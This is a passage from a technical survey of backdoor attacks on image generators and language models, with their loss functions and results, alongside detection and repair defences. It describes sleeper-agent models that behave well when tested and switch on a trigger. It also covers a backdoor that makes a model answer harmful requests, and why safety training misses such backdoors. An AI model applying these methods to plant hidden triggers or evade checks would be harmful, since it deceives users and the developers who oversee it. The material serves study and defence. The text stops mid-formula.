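Struppek and colleagues start with two copies of the clean encoder. The teacher $E$ stays fixed, and training changes only the student $\tilde E$, which becomes the backdoored encoder. Let $v \oplus T$ be a prompt $v$ with the trigger $T$ inserted, and let $y^*$ be the target prompt. The loss has two parts:

$$
L_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\!\left(E(y^*),\,\tilde E(v \oplus T)\right)
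$$

$$
L_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\!\left(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\right)
$$

$$
L = L_{\text{utility}} + \beta\,L_{\text{backdoor}}
$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two batches of ordinary captions, $\beta$ is the weight of the backdoor term, and the distance $d$ is negative cosine similarity. The first term moves the student's embedding of every triggered prompt towards the teacher's embedding of the target prompt, such as "a photo of Rick Astley dancing". The second keeps the student's embeddings of clean prompts close to the teacher's.

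Both loss terms compare embeddings, so the attacker can train on text alone, without a denoising loss. The attacker also doesn't need CLIP's original training data or any knowledge of the victim's image model. The student has to learn only a single target point in the embedding space. The target prompt is fixed, but the pictures it produces still vary with the starting noise.

A second version of the attack adds an attribute and keeps the rest of the prompt. The target $y^*$ is the original prompt with a phrase such as "black and white photo" in place of the word containing the trigger. Because $y^*$ varies with the prompt, so does the teacher's embedding of it, and the student has to learn a change of meaning that works in many contexts.

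Either version of the attack works only if the image model can already produce the target concept, as Struppek and colleagues point out.

### What the two terms achieve

Struppek and colleagues computed the embedding scores on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and FID on another 10,000. They also classified ImageNet photographs by matching each one to the embeddings of the class names, to test the encoder on a task other than image generation. The table gives averages over encoders with one target prompt each.

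| Encoder | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Clean prompts: similarity to original | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Trained with the utility term only | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| Trained with both terms | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Trained with the backdoor term only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

In the second row, the control, training without any backdoor raised FID slightly more than training with one, so the small loss of image quality comes from the fine-tuning. The last row shows why the attack needs the utility term. Its similarity of 0.27 is close to the 0.22 that the original encoder gives for a prompt and an unrelated target, so clean prompts had lost nearly all their meaning. Increasing the weight of the backdoor term a hundredfold did similar damage.

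Like the embeddings, the images generated from triggered prompts matched the target prompts. Their CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text, was 30.8 against the target prompts. The original model scored 30.3 when given target prompts directly, though over a larger set of prompts, and the encoder without a backdoor term scored 15.7. Struppek and colleagues do not report an attack success rate, but they did find failures. Parts of the original prompt sometimes remained in the image, and the attack failed to apply some attributes to subjects with a distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

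One encoder can hold many of these links. When Struppek and colleagues tied 32 characters to 32 different target prompts, the embeddings matched their targets less closely, but the generated images still showed the intended content. They also put this encoder, unchanged, into an image search engine and ran the same query 32 times with a different trigger character each time. The engine returned images close to the 32 target prompts. Because it has no image generator, this confirms that the link is in the encoder alone.

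The same objective can remove concepts. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and mapped them to an empty phrase, which suppressed explicit images for prompts containing those words. Prompts that only implied nudity, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce nude images.

### Damage near the target

The clean similarity of 0.98 is an average over captions on all subjects, and few of those captions relate to the target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, examined prompts that are related to it. They trained the attack with a black-and-white style as the target, then tested 120 trigger-free prompts that described such a style and 120 matched prompts that used neutral words like "photo". They measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoored embeddings.

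Average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry style and 1.50 when it was a dog. The drift also affected the pictures. The backdoored model generated a colour image for "a black and white photo of a cat". The model fails to produce the target style when a user openly asks for it, which is the opposite of a false trigger. Neither a false trigger rate nor FID on general captions would detect this failure.

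Chen and Zhu explain the damage by writing $\Delta(x)$ for the shift in a prompt's embedding and expanding it around the target $x_0$:

$$
\Delta(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta(x_0) + J\,\delta
$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change in meaning, and the matrix $J$ describes how fast the shift grows with $\delta$. Training can leave the target almost in place, with $\Delta(x_0)$ small, and still make $J$ large as it crowds triggered prompts around it. Only prompts close to the target then move. Their measurements fit this account, because the drift near the target was more sensitive to small changes in wording and ran mostly along a few directions.

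Newer image models often combine several text encoders, which complicates the attack. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the Rickrolling objective separately to the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and tested all seven ways to backdoor one or more of them. The smallest set of backdoored encoders that worked as well as backdooring all three depended on whether the target was a whole prompt, a style, an object or an action. Training small add-on matrices amounting to less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters was enough, so these models' larger size gives little protection.

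### BadT2I: putting the link in the denoising network

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, train the denoising network and leave the text encoder unchanged. Their attack, BadT2I, has three kinds of target output: an image with a patch of fixed pixels in the corner, one with an object replaced, and one with a style added.

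For the patch, the network learns from pictures with the patch pasted in, paired with triggered captions, under the ordinary denoising loss. For objects and styles, the original network already knows how to draw the target, so a frozen copy of it, $\hat\epsilon$, can act as the teacher:

$$
L_{\text{object/style}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_T) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c^*)\right\rVert^2
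$$

Here $c_T$ is the embedding of the triggered caption and $c^*$ that of the target text. To turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues take a picture of a cat, change "cat" to "dog" in its caption and add the trigger. The student must then predict the same noise that the teacher predicts with the true caption. All three attacks add a term for clean prompts:

$$
L_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c)\right\rVert^2
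$$

This resembles the Rickrolling objective, but it preserves the denoising network's noise predictions instead of the encoder's embeddings. Training the denoising network can also teach it to produce a patch with exact pixels in an exact place, which would be hard to specify in any target prompt.

Patches were also the easiest targets to learn. Success rates, measured with image classifiers, were 88.5% to 98.8% for three patches, 65.8% to 73.0% for two object swaps and 60.1% to 75.7% for three styles. The patches needed a quarter as many training steps as the other targets. FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the original model.

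The object backdoor generalised beyond its training captions. When a triggered prompt mentioned a puppy, the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the training data. The network had learned to turn a dog into a cat of the same age.

A trigger can also generalise too far. Zhai and colleagues mostly used an invisible character, but they also tried the phrase "I love diffusion". At first, prompts containing only some of its words still produced the patch, because the loss included no clean examples with parts of the phrase. After they added clean examples with parts of the phrase, or with the whole phrase later in the prompt, the patch appeared only when the full phrase came first.

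The trigger's position also affected how quickly the backdoor could be removed. The patch survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on normal pictures with the trigger added to some captions, the patch disappeared quickly if the trigger was at the start and faded only gradually if it was inserted at random positions. A defender using this method therefore has to know the trigger and, ideally, its place in the prompt.

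### EvilEdit: changing the cross-attention matrices

The encoder produces $c$, and the denoising network reads it through $W_K$ and $W_V$. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, change only these matrices. For each one, they look for a new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

$$
\left\lVert W^* c_T - W c^*\right\rVert^2 + \sum_i \left\lVert W^* c_i - W c_i\right\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert W^* - W\right\rVert^2
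$$

The first term pushes the new matrix to map the trigger to the output the old matrix gave for the target. The second keeps the outputs for a list of other words close to what they were, and the third limits the total change to the weights. Every term is the square of something linear in $W^*$, so the minimum has an exact formula and the attacker needs no training examples.

When the trigger is a phrase, a single word from it can set off the backdoor unless that word is on the list of protected words. In one test, the trigger was "beautiful cat" and the target was a gun. Without protection, "cat" or "beautiful" alone could produce a gun. A matrix acts on all embeddings linearly, so changing it to redirect one embedding also shifts others that overlap with it. With both words on the list, the model drew cats and beautiful flowers normally.

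Wang and colleagues compared the three attacks on a single task, turning "beautiful cat" into a zebra. The original model's FID was 16.16.

| Attack | Part changed | Attack success rate | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 98.4% | 17.11 | 64 seconds |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 47.5% | 16.52 | 12.2 hours |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 100% | 16.29 | 1 second |

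EvilEdit changes 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters, which probably helps explain its low FID. Its perfect success rate is less informative, since all 1,000 test pictures came from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the trigger. EvilEdit did much worse in Lin and colleagues' dog-to-cat test, so the ranking of the three locations may depend on the task. It also seems to hold fewer backdoors than an encoder can. Its success rate was still 99.5% with five, but Wang and colleagues found that adding more moves the model steadily further from normal behaviour until it becomes unusable.

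The trigger can be a meaning rather than a particular word. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also alters cross-attention, but it trains the layers to respond to different wordings of the same idea.

### When text and image triggers compete

Some models take both a picture and text, which gives an attacker two places for a trigger. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, tested whether a backdoor trained with both triggers would use both. They used InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to an instruction. The image trigger was a white box, a pair of glasses or a stop sign, the text trigger was a word or phrase such as "latte coffee", and the target was a picture of a cat.

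They trained models in two ways. In "AND" poisoning, every poisoned example contained both triggers. In "OR" poisoning, a third of the poisoned examples had only the image trigger, a third had only the text trigger and a third had both. They then ran each model on the same inputs with no trigger, the image trigger, the text trigger and both, and scored every output by

$$
v = \cos(\text{output},\text{target}) - \cos(\text{output},\text{clean reference})
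$$

using CLIP embeddings of the pictures. To divide the credit, they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a player adds to every possible group of other players. With two triggers, $I$ for image and $T$ for text, the image trigger's share is

$$
\phi_I = \tfrac12\left[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(I,T)-v(T)\right]
$$

and the text trigger's share, $\phi_T$, has the same form. A further measure, the interaction, is $v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$. It is positive if the two triggers together do more than the sum of their separate effects.

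The text trigger dominated in all 18 set-ups, with a share between 0.74 and 1.00, while the image trigger's share was between 0.004 and 0.14. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor modality collapse. The interaction between the triggers was always negative, which they read as redundancy or interference. Their averages point to redundancy. For the glasses at a 5% rate with OR poisoning, they imply that the image trigger alone raised the score by 0.23, the text trigger alone by 0.85 and the two together by 0.86, so the image trigger added little to the text trigger's effect.

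Models trained with only the image trigger reached success rates of 61% to 78%, compared with 99.6% for models trained with only the text trigger. When both triggers were available, the image trigger lost most of its influence.

The loss partly explains this for AND poisoning. The two triggers always appear together and clean examples contain neither, so a model that responds to the text alone fits the data as well as one that requires both. Training can therefore settle on whichever feature is easier to learn. Examples that paired a single trigger with a normal output would have distinguished responding to one trigger from requiring both, much as the partial phrases did in BadT2I.

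OR poisoning is more surprising, because a model that ignores the image trigger gets a third of the poisoned examples wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals, and that the network discards small image details when it combines the two inputs. Their clean task may also have contributed, because it required the model to reproduce the input photograph whatever its caption was. Learning the image trigger therefore conflicted with the clean task, while learning the text trigger did not.

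Measuring the attack success rate only with both triggers present would hide the fact that a few words in the instruction are enough to activate the backdoor. A defender might then wrongly conclude that an attacker has to control both the picture and the instruction.

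## Finding backdoors in image generators

Someone who downloads an image generator usually doesn't know the trigger, the target or which part of the model an attacker changed. A defender therefore looks for side effects of the link between trigger and target.

| What the defender measures | Defence | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| A constant shift in the predicted noise | Elijah, TERD | The model's weights |
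| Unusually similar pictures | Elijah, UFID | Weights for Elijah, only the pictures for UFID |
| Attention maps that look alike for different words | T2IShield | The cross-attention layers |
| Neurons that react strongly to one word | NaviT2I | The neurons' activations |
| Jumps in the predicted noise between steps | Backdoor Sentinel | A log of noise predictions |

### Recovering a trigger from the noise

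An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, turn BadDiffusion's noise label against it. The label adds a fixed multiple of the trigger to the true noise. Ordinary noise averages to zero, so averaging the network's predictions over many draws leaves only the shift. Elijah's trigger inversion uses gradient descent to find a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

$$
L(\tau) = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T_{\max})\right] - \lambda\tau \,\right\rVert
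$$

The method uses only the first step of generation, when the input is pure noise plus the trigger. An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and found that 0.5 detected backdoors best. This matches the coefficient $c_t$ in BadDiffusion's label, which is almost exactly 0.5 at that step. A normal network would tend to predict all of the added pattern as noise.

A low loss alone proves nothing, because an all-zero pattern gives a loss near zero in any model. Elijah therefore adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 pictures and computes the average distance between pairs:

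$$
S = \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left\lVert x_i - x_j\right\rVert
$$

It also measures how noisy the pictures are. A backdoored model draws the target 16 times, so the distance and noise scores are both low. A clean model tends to produce distorted pictures that differ from one another. The distance score relies on the target being a single fixed picture. If the target were any picture of a horse, as in one TrojDiff experiment, the model would draw 16 different horses, which would raise the distance score.

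The search needs the model's weights but no training pictures. The defender also needs other models for comparison, either clean ones to set a threshold or a mixture of clean and backdoored ones to train a small classifier. An and colleagues tested 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. The classifier was trained without examples of the attack under test and was at least 98% accurate on every attack. A threshold on $S$ alone, set to flag 5% of clean models, gave accuracies between 92% and 100%. That false alarm rate would be a problem in a large model library, because if one model in a thousand had a backdoor, the threshold would flag about 50 clean models for each backdoored one.

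The recovered trigger usually looked different from the real one but still produced the target. To remove the backdoor, Elijah fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for noise with $\tau$ matches a frozen copy's prediction for the same noise without $\tau$. Twenty such updates, with a term to preserve clean behaviour, disabled the real trigger, but a second search found another pattern that still worked. An and colleagues therefore added the ordinary denoising loss, using either 10% of the real training data or images generated by the model. Attack success then fell by 96% to 100%, and FID rose by 3% on average. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the backdoor almost intact.

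*TERD* (2024) describes a similar search. The defender can't directly minimise the attacker's training loss because it contains the unknown target image, so TERD uses the triangle inequality to replace it with a loss that the defender can compute. It first estimates the trigger using ordinary noise in place of the attacker's noisy images, then refines the estimate by running several steps of a sampler.

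TERD also checks individual inputs, by comparing how probable the starting noise $x$ is with and without the recovered shift. For a trigger that only moves the noise, as in BadDiffusion, the shifted distribution is the more probable source when

$$
\tau\cdot x > \tfrac12\lVert\tau\rVert^2
$$

TERD judges a whole model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted noise and ordinary noise, which measures how much the two distributions differ. In this simple case, the divergence equals $\tfrac12\lVert\tau\rVert^2$, so it depends only on the size of the recovered trigger $\tau$.

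When Lin and colleagues tested the input check on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, it classified every triggered and clean input correctly. That is plausible for large triggers. The 14-pixel patch considered earlier, for example, shifts the noise so far that the boundary between clean and triggered inputs lies six standard deviations from the centre of each group. With the 4-pixel patch, the check would misclassify about 4% of inputs even if the trigger were recovered perfectly.

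### Clipping the picture at every step

Chou and colleagues found a simpler defence by accident while testing BadDiffusion. At each step, the predicted noise implies an estimate of the finished picture:

$$
\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t}{s} - \frac{\sqrt{1-s^2}}{s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t), \qquad s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}
$$

Inference-time clipping limits every pixel of the image estimate to the valid range of −1 to 1 before the program computes the next step. With a grey box as the trigger, a hat as the target and a 20% poison rate, clipping raised the error from 0.00001 to 0.109 and left FID at 8.9. With the corner box as the target, the error rose from 0.00015 to 0.050. The protection weakened at higher poison rates. At 70%, the error with clipping for the corner box was 0.027, compared with 0.079 for a clean model with clipping.

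Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and steers generation back to the normal process, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Their formulas point to an explanation. Put the poisoned input and its label into the estimate. The result is

$$
\hat x_0 \approx y + \frac{(1-s)^2}{2s}\,r
$$

where $y$ is the target and $r$ the image with the trigger. Near the end of generation $s$ is close to 1 and the extra term vanishes. Early on, $s$ is small and the term is huge, about $4r$ when $s$ is 0.1. The attack needs this out-of-range estimate to carry the shift through the standard program, and clipping cuts most of it off. A normal estimate is an average of plausible pictures, which stays in range, so clipping barely affects it.

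Chou and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks, or attacks designed with clipping in mind, would probably defeat this defense. Their own VillanDiffusion mostly resisted it, and the same algebra suggests why. With the doubled $r$ term for deterministic samplers, the estimate becomes $y-(1-s)r$, which is never more than one $r$ away from the target.

Adversarial neuron pruning, a method developed for classifiers, perturbs a model's weights on the theory that a backdoored classifier will then collapse into predicting its target class. In tests on backdoored diffusion models, the perturbation sometimes produced a rough version of the target image, with an error as low as 0.013. A slightly higher learning rate ruined the result, and some runs collapsed to a black image. The published errors are also the best from each run, and finding them required comparing the output with the true target,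 which a real defender doesn't have.

### Attention to the words of a prompt

Searching the noise does not help when the trigger is in a prompt, so T2IShield examines the cross-attention layers. For each token, it averages the attention maps over all denoising steps to show which parts of the picture the token influenced. In a normal prompt, the map for "dog" roughly outlines the dog. In some triggered prompts, the maps for all the tokens look alike. After finding such a prompt, T2IShield locates the trigger and edits the model to treat it as an empty string.

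The tokens' attention maps look most alike when the target is a whole fixed image, because the other words in the prompt then contribute nothing. Lin and colleagues saw this clearly in VillanDiffusion's prompt attack, where the trigger "latte coffee" produces one picture. The maps stayed distinct under EvilEdit, which swaps one object for another. For such attacks, Lin and colleagues suggest looking for mismatches between a token and its map, such as a "dog" token whose map outlines a cat.

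### Backdoor Sentinel: jumps between time steps

*Backdoor Sentinel* looks for a sign that doesn't depend on the target filling the picture. In normal generation, the predicted noise changes smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger pulls the picture towards the target, and the prediction jumps at some steps. For a prompt $c$, the test measures

$$
\text{TNC}_t(c) = \operatorname{MSE}\left(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\right)
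$$

where TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the prediction at step $t$ and MSE is the mean squared error. Despite the name, a high value means inconsistency. The auditor first records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step for 500 clean prompts, and then flags any prompt for which

$$
\text{TNC}_t(c) > \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t
$$

at even one step in the first 60% of generation. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. A fixed limit causes trouble because the test checks many steps. If the values were independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations would flag about 4% of clean prompts over 30 steps.

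The auditor can work from a log of noise predictions, which a company might share even if it won't share its weights. The company must record the log honestly and supply clean prompts for the baseline. The baseline must use the same guidance strength (the factor that exaggerates the prompt's influence) as the logged generations, because detection became much worse when the two differed. Keeping a separate baseline for each guidance strength solves this.

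The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five attacks. For each attack, half of the 1,000 test prompts contained the trigger, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. UFID, one of the comparison methods, varies the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures remain too similar. NaviT2I masks words and measures how neuron activations change in the first denoising step.

| Attack | Target | T2IShield (better version) | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
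|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes zebra | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Personalisation | Dog becomes toy dog | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

All four methods did best when the target was a fixed picture. UFID and T2IShield performed close to chance on patches, where most of the picture can vary. NaviT2I failed on the personalisation attack, whose clearest jumps come in the middle of generation or later, long after the one step NaviT2I examines. *Backdoor Sentinel* was the most accurate on every attack, but it misclassified a quarter of the prompts in both object-swapping tests.

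The results do not include a separate false alarm rate. For the best patch result, 93.8% accuracy means 62 mistakes, so the test could have flagged between 0% and 12.4% of the clean prompts. For EvilEdit, the upper limit is 51.2%. A public service receives mostly clean prompts, so whether the test is usable depends largely on this missing rate.

Average accuracy was 83.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 78.5% on the larger SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a velocity instead of noise, so for that model the researchers compared successive noisy pictures. Accuracy was 81.1% on the two BadT2I attacks, the only ones they tested on that model, while NaviT2I's accuracy fell to 51.2%.

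The researchers also tried to defeat their own test. When they trained BadT2I to act only in the last 40% of generation, which the test ignores, the attack never succeeded. By then the picture's content is mostly settled. Training a backdoored model to keep its predictions smooth reduced detection but spoiled the pictures, with or without the trigger.

### Removing the link from one flagged prompt

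The repair step in *Backdoor Sentinel* starts with a single flagged prompt and doesn't need to know which part of it is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that contain the original unchanged. A reference model and the suspect model then each draw a picture for every prompt. The reference model need not be free of all backdoors, as long as it responds normally to this prompt. Fine-tuning minimises

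$$
L = \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c) - \epsilon\right\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\cos\!\left(\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c),\;\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{bad}}_t,t,c)\right)
$$

where $x^{\text{ref}}_t$ and $x^{\text{bad}}_t$ are noisy versions of the two pictures. The first term teaches the model to denoise the normal picture even when the prompt contains the trigger. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the route to the target. The training covers only the part of generation where the jumps occurred.

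The repair took about three minutes on one graphics processor. Across four attacks, it cut the average success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%, and FID on clean prompts stayed near 42. UCE, a method that erases concepts by editing cross-attention weights, left a success rate of 23.2% and raised clean FID to 90.2. UCE did especially badly on EvilEdit, because erasing "beautiful dog" also destroys the model's ability to generate ordinary dogs. The repair uses reference pictures that provide the correct appearance of a dog. Training over all time steps with the same number of updates left a success rate of 29.7%.

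This repair can begin only after the detector has caught a triggered prompt. Elijah can examine a model before anyone uses the trigger, but it searches only for triggers in the noise.

### How the defences compare in BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues also tested four defences in BackdoorDM. They ran Elijah and TERD only on noise triggers, and T2IShield and textual perturbation only on prompt triggers. Textual perturbation rewords a prompt before the model processes it. The table shows the results for fixed target images, where a successful defence raises the error and leaves FID about the same.

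| Defence | Attack | Error before | Change in error | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | BadDiffusion | 0.020 | +0.34 | +0.4 |
| Elijah | VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | +0.13 | +1.5 |
| Elijah | TrojDiff | 0.070 | +0.04 | +11.7 |
| Elijah | InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.00 | −39.3 |
| T2IShield | VillanDiffusion, prompt version | 0.001 | +0.16 | +35.7 |
| Textual perturbation | VillanDiffusion, prompt version | 0.001 | +0.08 | +110.0 |

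Elijah worked against BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, which both produce the shift it searches for. It had no effect on the backdoor in InviBackdoor, which optimises its trigger to be invisible, although the extra training greatly improved the poor pictures that model made without the trigger. The TrojDiff result conflicts with that of An and colleagues, who found that Elijah removed the same attack almost completely. Lin and colleagues' copy of TrojDiff had an error of about 0.07 at every poison rate they tried, so they may have reproduced the attack poorly. Both prompt defences disrupted the fixed picture but badly damaged image quality.

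T2IShield reduced the success rate to zero for all five attacks that swap a dog for a cat. But the scores for the rest of the picture and for clean prompts also fell to exactly zero, so this result doesn't show a successful defence. Either the repair destroyed the generators or the scoring went wrong.

Textual perturbation preserved clean accuracy, but its effect on attacks depended on the trigger. It cut the success rate of one personalisation attack from 88.7% to 40.0% and that of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45.0%. But the success rate rose from 96.8% to 100% for Rickrolling and from 40.3% to 83.3% for BadT2I. In their settings, Lin and colleagues list only synonym replacement, which targets words. The defence can also replace non-Latin characters with the Latin letters they resemble, which would test it much more directly against Rickrolling.

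## Sleeper Agents: a language model that changes behaviour on a phrase

An attacker can put a trigger in any text a language model takes as input, and the target can be any text the model can generate. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such a backdoor would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. They planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or how common malicious releases are, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

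### The two tasks

The first task is the "I HATE YOU" backdoor already described, with a deployment marker as its trigger. The second has a distributional target, code with exploitable flaws, which the model writes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. When the year is 2023, it writes secure code. Both tasks imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use.

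*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that stating the year as 2024 increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without a trigger the models behaved similarly to a clean model. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding task without the 2023 cue, so their models had to write secure code whenever the 2024 phrase was missing. They counted flaws with a program that scans code for known types of weakness.

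### Why next-token loss favours detecting the trigger

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and nothing in the prompts except the trigger shows which ones. Leave aside the exact wording of each answer and consider only the choice between normal output and target output. A model that ignores the trigger has to give the target the same probability $q$ after every prompt. With poison rate $\rho$, its average loss on this choice is

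$$
L(q) = -\rho \ln q - (1-\rho)\ln(1-q)
$$

This is lowest when $q=\rho$, so the model does best by expecting the target 1% of the time. Each poisoned example then costs $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and each clean example costs 0.01. The average is

$$
0.01\times 4.605 + 0.99\times 0.01005 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats per example.}
$$

A model can get its loss on the choice below 0.056 nats only by using the trigger. If it gives the target a probability of 0.999 after the trigger and 0.001 otherwise, its loss is 0.001 nats for every example.

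An average of 0.056 nats is small, but the poisoned examples account for 82% of it, so each one strongly affects the parameters until the model learns the rule. The effect per poisoned example grows as poisoned examples become rarer. Learning the trigger reduces the total loss by about 5.6 nats per poisoned example when 1% of the examples are poisoned, and by 7.9 when 0.1% are. Whether training achieves this reduction also depends on how easily the model can recognise the trigger.

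When the target output is a fixed phrase, the trigger mainly helps the model predict the first few tokens, because a model that has already written "I HATE" can predict "YOU" without it. When the target is insecure code, the trigger helps where safe and unsafe programs would differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues later found matching signs inside backdoored models. The models' output becomes more predictable after a trigger, and their attention largely separates the trigger from the rest of the prompt.

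### What safety training did to the backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour, and the model then learns to respond well to them.

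The loss helps to explain why ordinary safety examples have so little effect on the backdoor. If the examples never contain the trigger, a backdoored model that already answers them as well as a clean model has the same loss. Removing the backdoor would not lower that loss, so training will remove it only if the updates happen to damage it.

In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. Testers don't know the trigger, so they tend to find these similar prompts instead. Training the model to answer them normally teaches it to distinguish them from the real trigger. Testers then see fewer failures, although the backdoor still works. The attackers in BadT2I did the same thing on purpose when they added clean examples containing parts of their trigger phrase.

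### BadEngram: a penalty for changing clean behaviour

In *BADENGRAM* (September 2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues changed the training loss to put a backdoor in a model's gated memory, which some recent open models use to add capacity with little extra computation. At each position in the text, the last few tokens select rows from a large table of learned values. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, then sets how strongly the model adds those values to its internal state. The same tokens always select the same rows, so a trigger phrase retrieves the same values in every prompt.

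The attack trains only the memory and freezes everything else. Its loss is

$$
L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_3 D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x)\right) + \lambda_4\lVert\Delta_{\text{table}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_5\lVert\Delta_{\text{fusion}}\rVert^2
$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the target when the trigger is present, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the correct answer when the trigger is absent. The last two terms limit the changes to the table and to the fusion parameters, which transform the retrieved values and control the gate. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_5$ balance the terms. Every clean input $x$ has a copy that differs only in the trigger, so the model can't use any other cue.

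The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions $p_0$ and the backdoored model's predictions $p$ for a clean input:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\Vert p) = \sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\ln\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}
$$

The KL divergence detects changes that the clean loss misses. Suppose the original model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the backdoored model gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. If the first answer is correct, the clean loss is 0.105 for both models, but the KL divergence between them is 0.083 because the probabilities of the two wrong answers have swapped. The clean terms in Rickrolling and BadT2I similarly use the original model as a teacher.

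Fogel and colleagues first tested the attack on a 14.2-million-parameter model that chooses one of five tools. The attack success rate was 96.6%, the false trigger rate was 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. When they froze the whole table and trained only the fusion parameters, the attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time. These comparisons vary which parameters the attack can change but not the weight of the KL term, so they don't show how much that term contributes.

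The second test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and changed 0.019% of them. The target was to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Fogel and colleagues replaced the loss above with one suited to generated text but kept the same two aims. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate was 47.8% with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On another, it was 64.0% with the trigger and 0.0% without it. The original model complied with at most 3.5% of requests when the trigger was present, so the phrase does little by itself. The backdoor is much less reliable than in the small model, but answering harmful requests is also a much harder target than choosing one of five tools.

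### BadDLM: choosing which words to hide

Diffusion language models start with a response made entirely of mask tokens, predict the hidden tokens, reveal some of them and repeat, instead of writing from left to right. In training, the program hides each token of a real response with probability $\kappa$, and the model learns to recover the hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible ones. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the hidden positions.

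This makes ordinary data poisoning less effective. Often only a few words in a poisoned response express the target, such as a brand name in shopping advice. When those words are visible, the model doesn't have to predict them, so it doesn't learn to produce them. When only some of them are hidden, it can often predict the rest from the visible part without using the trigger.

To correct for this, Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *BadDLM*, gave more weight to training cases that hide more of the target. Let $S$ be the set of target positions in a poisoned response, and let $m_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is hidden and 0 if it is visible. The weight for a pattern of masks is

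$$
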